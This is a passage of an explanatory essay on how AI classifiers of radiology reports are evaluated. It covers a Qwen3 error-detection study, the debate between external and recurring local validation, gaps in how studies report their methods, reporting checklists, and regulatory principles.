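They then tested the model on 44,839 reports from a second hospital and describe its performance as stable. Accuracy there rounded to 100%, but balanced accuracy was 94%, compared with 98% at the first hospital. If that score is an average over all six labels (five kinds of mistake and "no error"), the model missed or mislabelled an average of about 2% of each kind of mistake at the first hospital and about 7% at the second. Accuracy didn't reflect the change because nearly all the reports had no mistakes. Both hospitals belong to the same university and the same two radiologists labelled their reports, so the test didn't cover a change of labelling rules.

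The comparison with people is less informative because all 300 reports in it contained a mistake, so it can't show whether Qwen3 or the radiologists would raise more false alarms. Qwen3 found and correctly categorised 96% of the mistakes, while the three radiologists managed between 45% and 67%.

The team ran the models on stored reports, and no radiologist corrected a report because of a flag, although the title calls this a real-world evaluation. The team also didn't grade mistakes by severity, so a misspelling counts as much as naming the wrong leg. A hospital that wants fewer operations on the wrong side would need to score wrong-side errors separately, then run the checker on its own reports without showing radiologists the flags. It would also need to test the checker on emergency reports, which the study excluded.

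### External validation or repeated local tests?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should have to pass tests at other hospitals before use. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, want the organisations that write clinical guidelines to require external validation and studies of whether patients benefit. They worry that models will otherwise remain at an early stage while unverified claims accumulate. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 paper on predictive AI in medicine, also considers external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the place that developed it.

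Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue for testing a model at each hospital before installing it and at intervals afterwards. They point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, whether or not they resemble the hospitals that will use the model, and that people then treat good results on one or two datasets as proof that the model works generally. They also argue that a model that relies on how a hospital operates shouldn't be expected to work everywhere. After criticism of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, its developer said it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

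Their argument applies to report classifiers too, because a report's text reflects local habits. For example, BERT's reliance on patient histories at Emory hurt its performance at the Mayo Clinic. They also suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent phase, but this produces a new model, which the hospital must test on fresh reports.

Van Calster and colleagues take a position between the two. They want both studies at many hospitals, to measure how much performance varies, and a local test before each installation. They question journals' demands for "an external validation" in every paper that presents a new model, because researchers may respond by publishing one favourable result. They say that even good results from dozens of places would not guarantee success at the next. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that readers may wrongly take "validated" to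 mean approved for clinical use.

A hospital choosing between products needs external test results, ideally from several hospitals like itself. Once it has chosen, only a local test can show whether the product works at that hospital. A hospital that builds a classifier only for its own use can reasonably skip the external test if it has a large, recent local one.

The main weakness of relying on local tests is that many hospitals can't do them well. A small clinic with 20 suitable reports a day would need almost a year to collect 7,000. Among US hospitals that used predictive AI of any kind in 2024, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% monitored it after installation, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025). But fewer did so for all or most of their models, according to the US government's health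 technology office, ASTP (2025). An analysis from the University of Minnesota School of Public Health found lower shares, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, and better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do both. The hospitals that depend most on bought software may therefore be the least able to test it, and they have the most to gain from good external evidence.

### What published studies leave out

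In *The reporting quality of natural language processing studies* (2021), Davidson, Poon and colleagues checked 164 studies published between 2015 and 2019 on radiology reports.

| Information in the paper | Share of studies |
|---|---:|
| Size of training set | 63.4% |
| Size of test set | 67.7% |
| Size of "validation" set | 45.7% |
| How the team sampled the reports | 43.3% |
| Agreement between labellers | 60.9% of 110 |
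| Test at another institution | 10.8% of 139 |

The 45.7% figure is easy to misread because Davidson and colleagues use "validation set" to mean separate data for evaluating a model in a clinical setting, not data for choosing between versions of it. Their count of 15 external tests is also uncertain, since Casey and colleagues counted only 10 in the same 164 studies. The share of studies reporting a test set rose from 40.9% in 2015 to 78.2% in 2019.

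External tests were more common in the 28 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed in 2025, but 20 of the 28 had none. The eight with external tests had a pooled sensitivity of 91%, compared with 90% for the rest. The two groups tested different classifiers on different tasks, so these figures don't show that classifiers keep their sensitivity on external data. The reference labels were the weakest point, because most of the studies didn't report how well their labellers agreed.

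Studies of generative models often omit other details, such as the model version and the prompt. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024, 93 of them about reports. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version and 41.1% the full prompt, while 26.0% gave no prompt at all. Without these details, a hospital can't tell whether the model it is about to install is the one in the paper. 41.5% of the studies used real hospital data as test cases. The review didn't count data splits or external tests.

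### Checklists and regulators

Several checklists are meant to fix this. TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM, both from 2024, are for studies of large language models. The items that Suh and colleagues took from them include the model version, the date of use, the full prompts, the source of the test data, how many times the researchers asked the model each question, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, covers the sources of the data, whether there was an external test, and the level at which the training and test sets are separate, for example by patient or by hospital.

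It is too early to judge the two newer checklists. The share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3% after TRIPOD-LLM appeared, but researchers had probably written many of the later papers before they could have read it. Even perfect compliance would only let readers see how a test was done. Fully describing a test does not make its result more reliable if the test had five positive reports or took its labels from the model under test. Davidson and colleagues found no clear link between how completely a study reported its methods and how well its classifier scored.

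In joint principles published in 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator also advised developers of medical devices that use machine learning to keep training and test sets independent, and to consider patients, sites and data collection methods as possible sources of overlap. Whether such principles apply to a report classifier depends mostly on its intended purpose. Software that moves a particular patient up a queue may count as a medical device. Software that counts fractures for an audit usually doesn't, so the hospital has to manage the risk of a bad audit.

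Certification doesn't show that software benefits patients either. Mansmann and Ön describe PHREND, certified German software that predicts which drug will work best for a patient with multiple sclerosis, and they know of only limited external validation for it. They calculate that a trial would need 1,380 patients in each group to show that PHREND raised the success rate from 65% to 70%. An equivalent study of a triage classifier would compare how soon patients with fractures get treatment with and without the classifier's flags.
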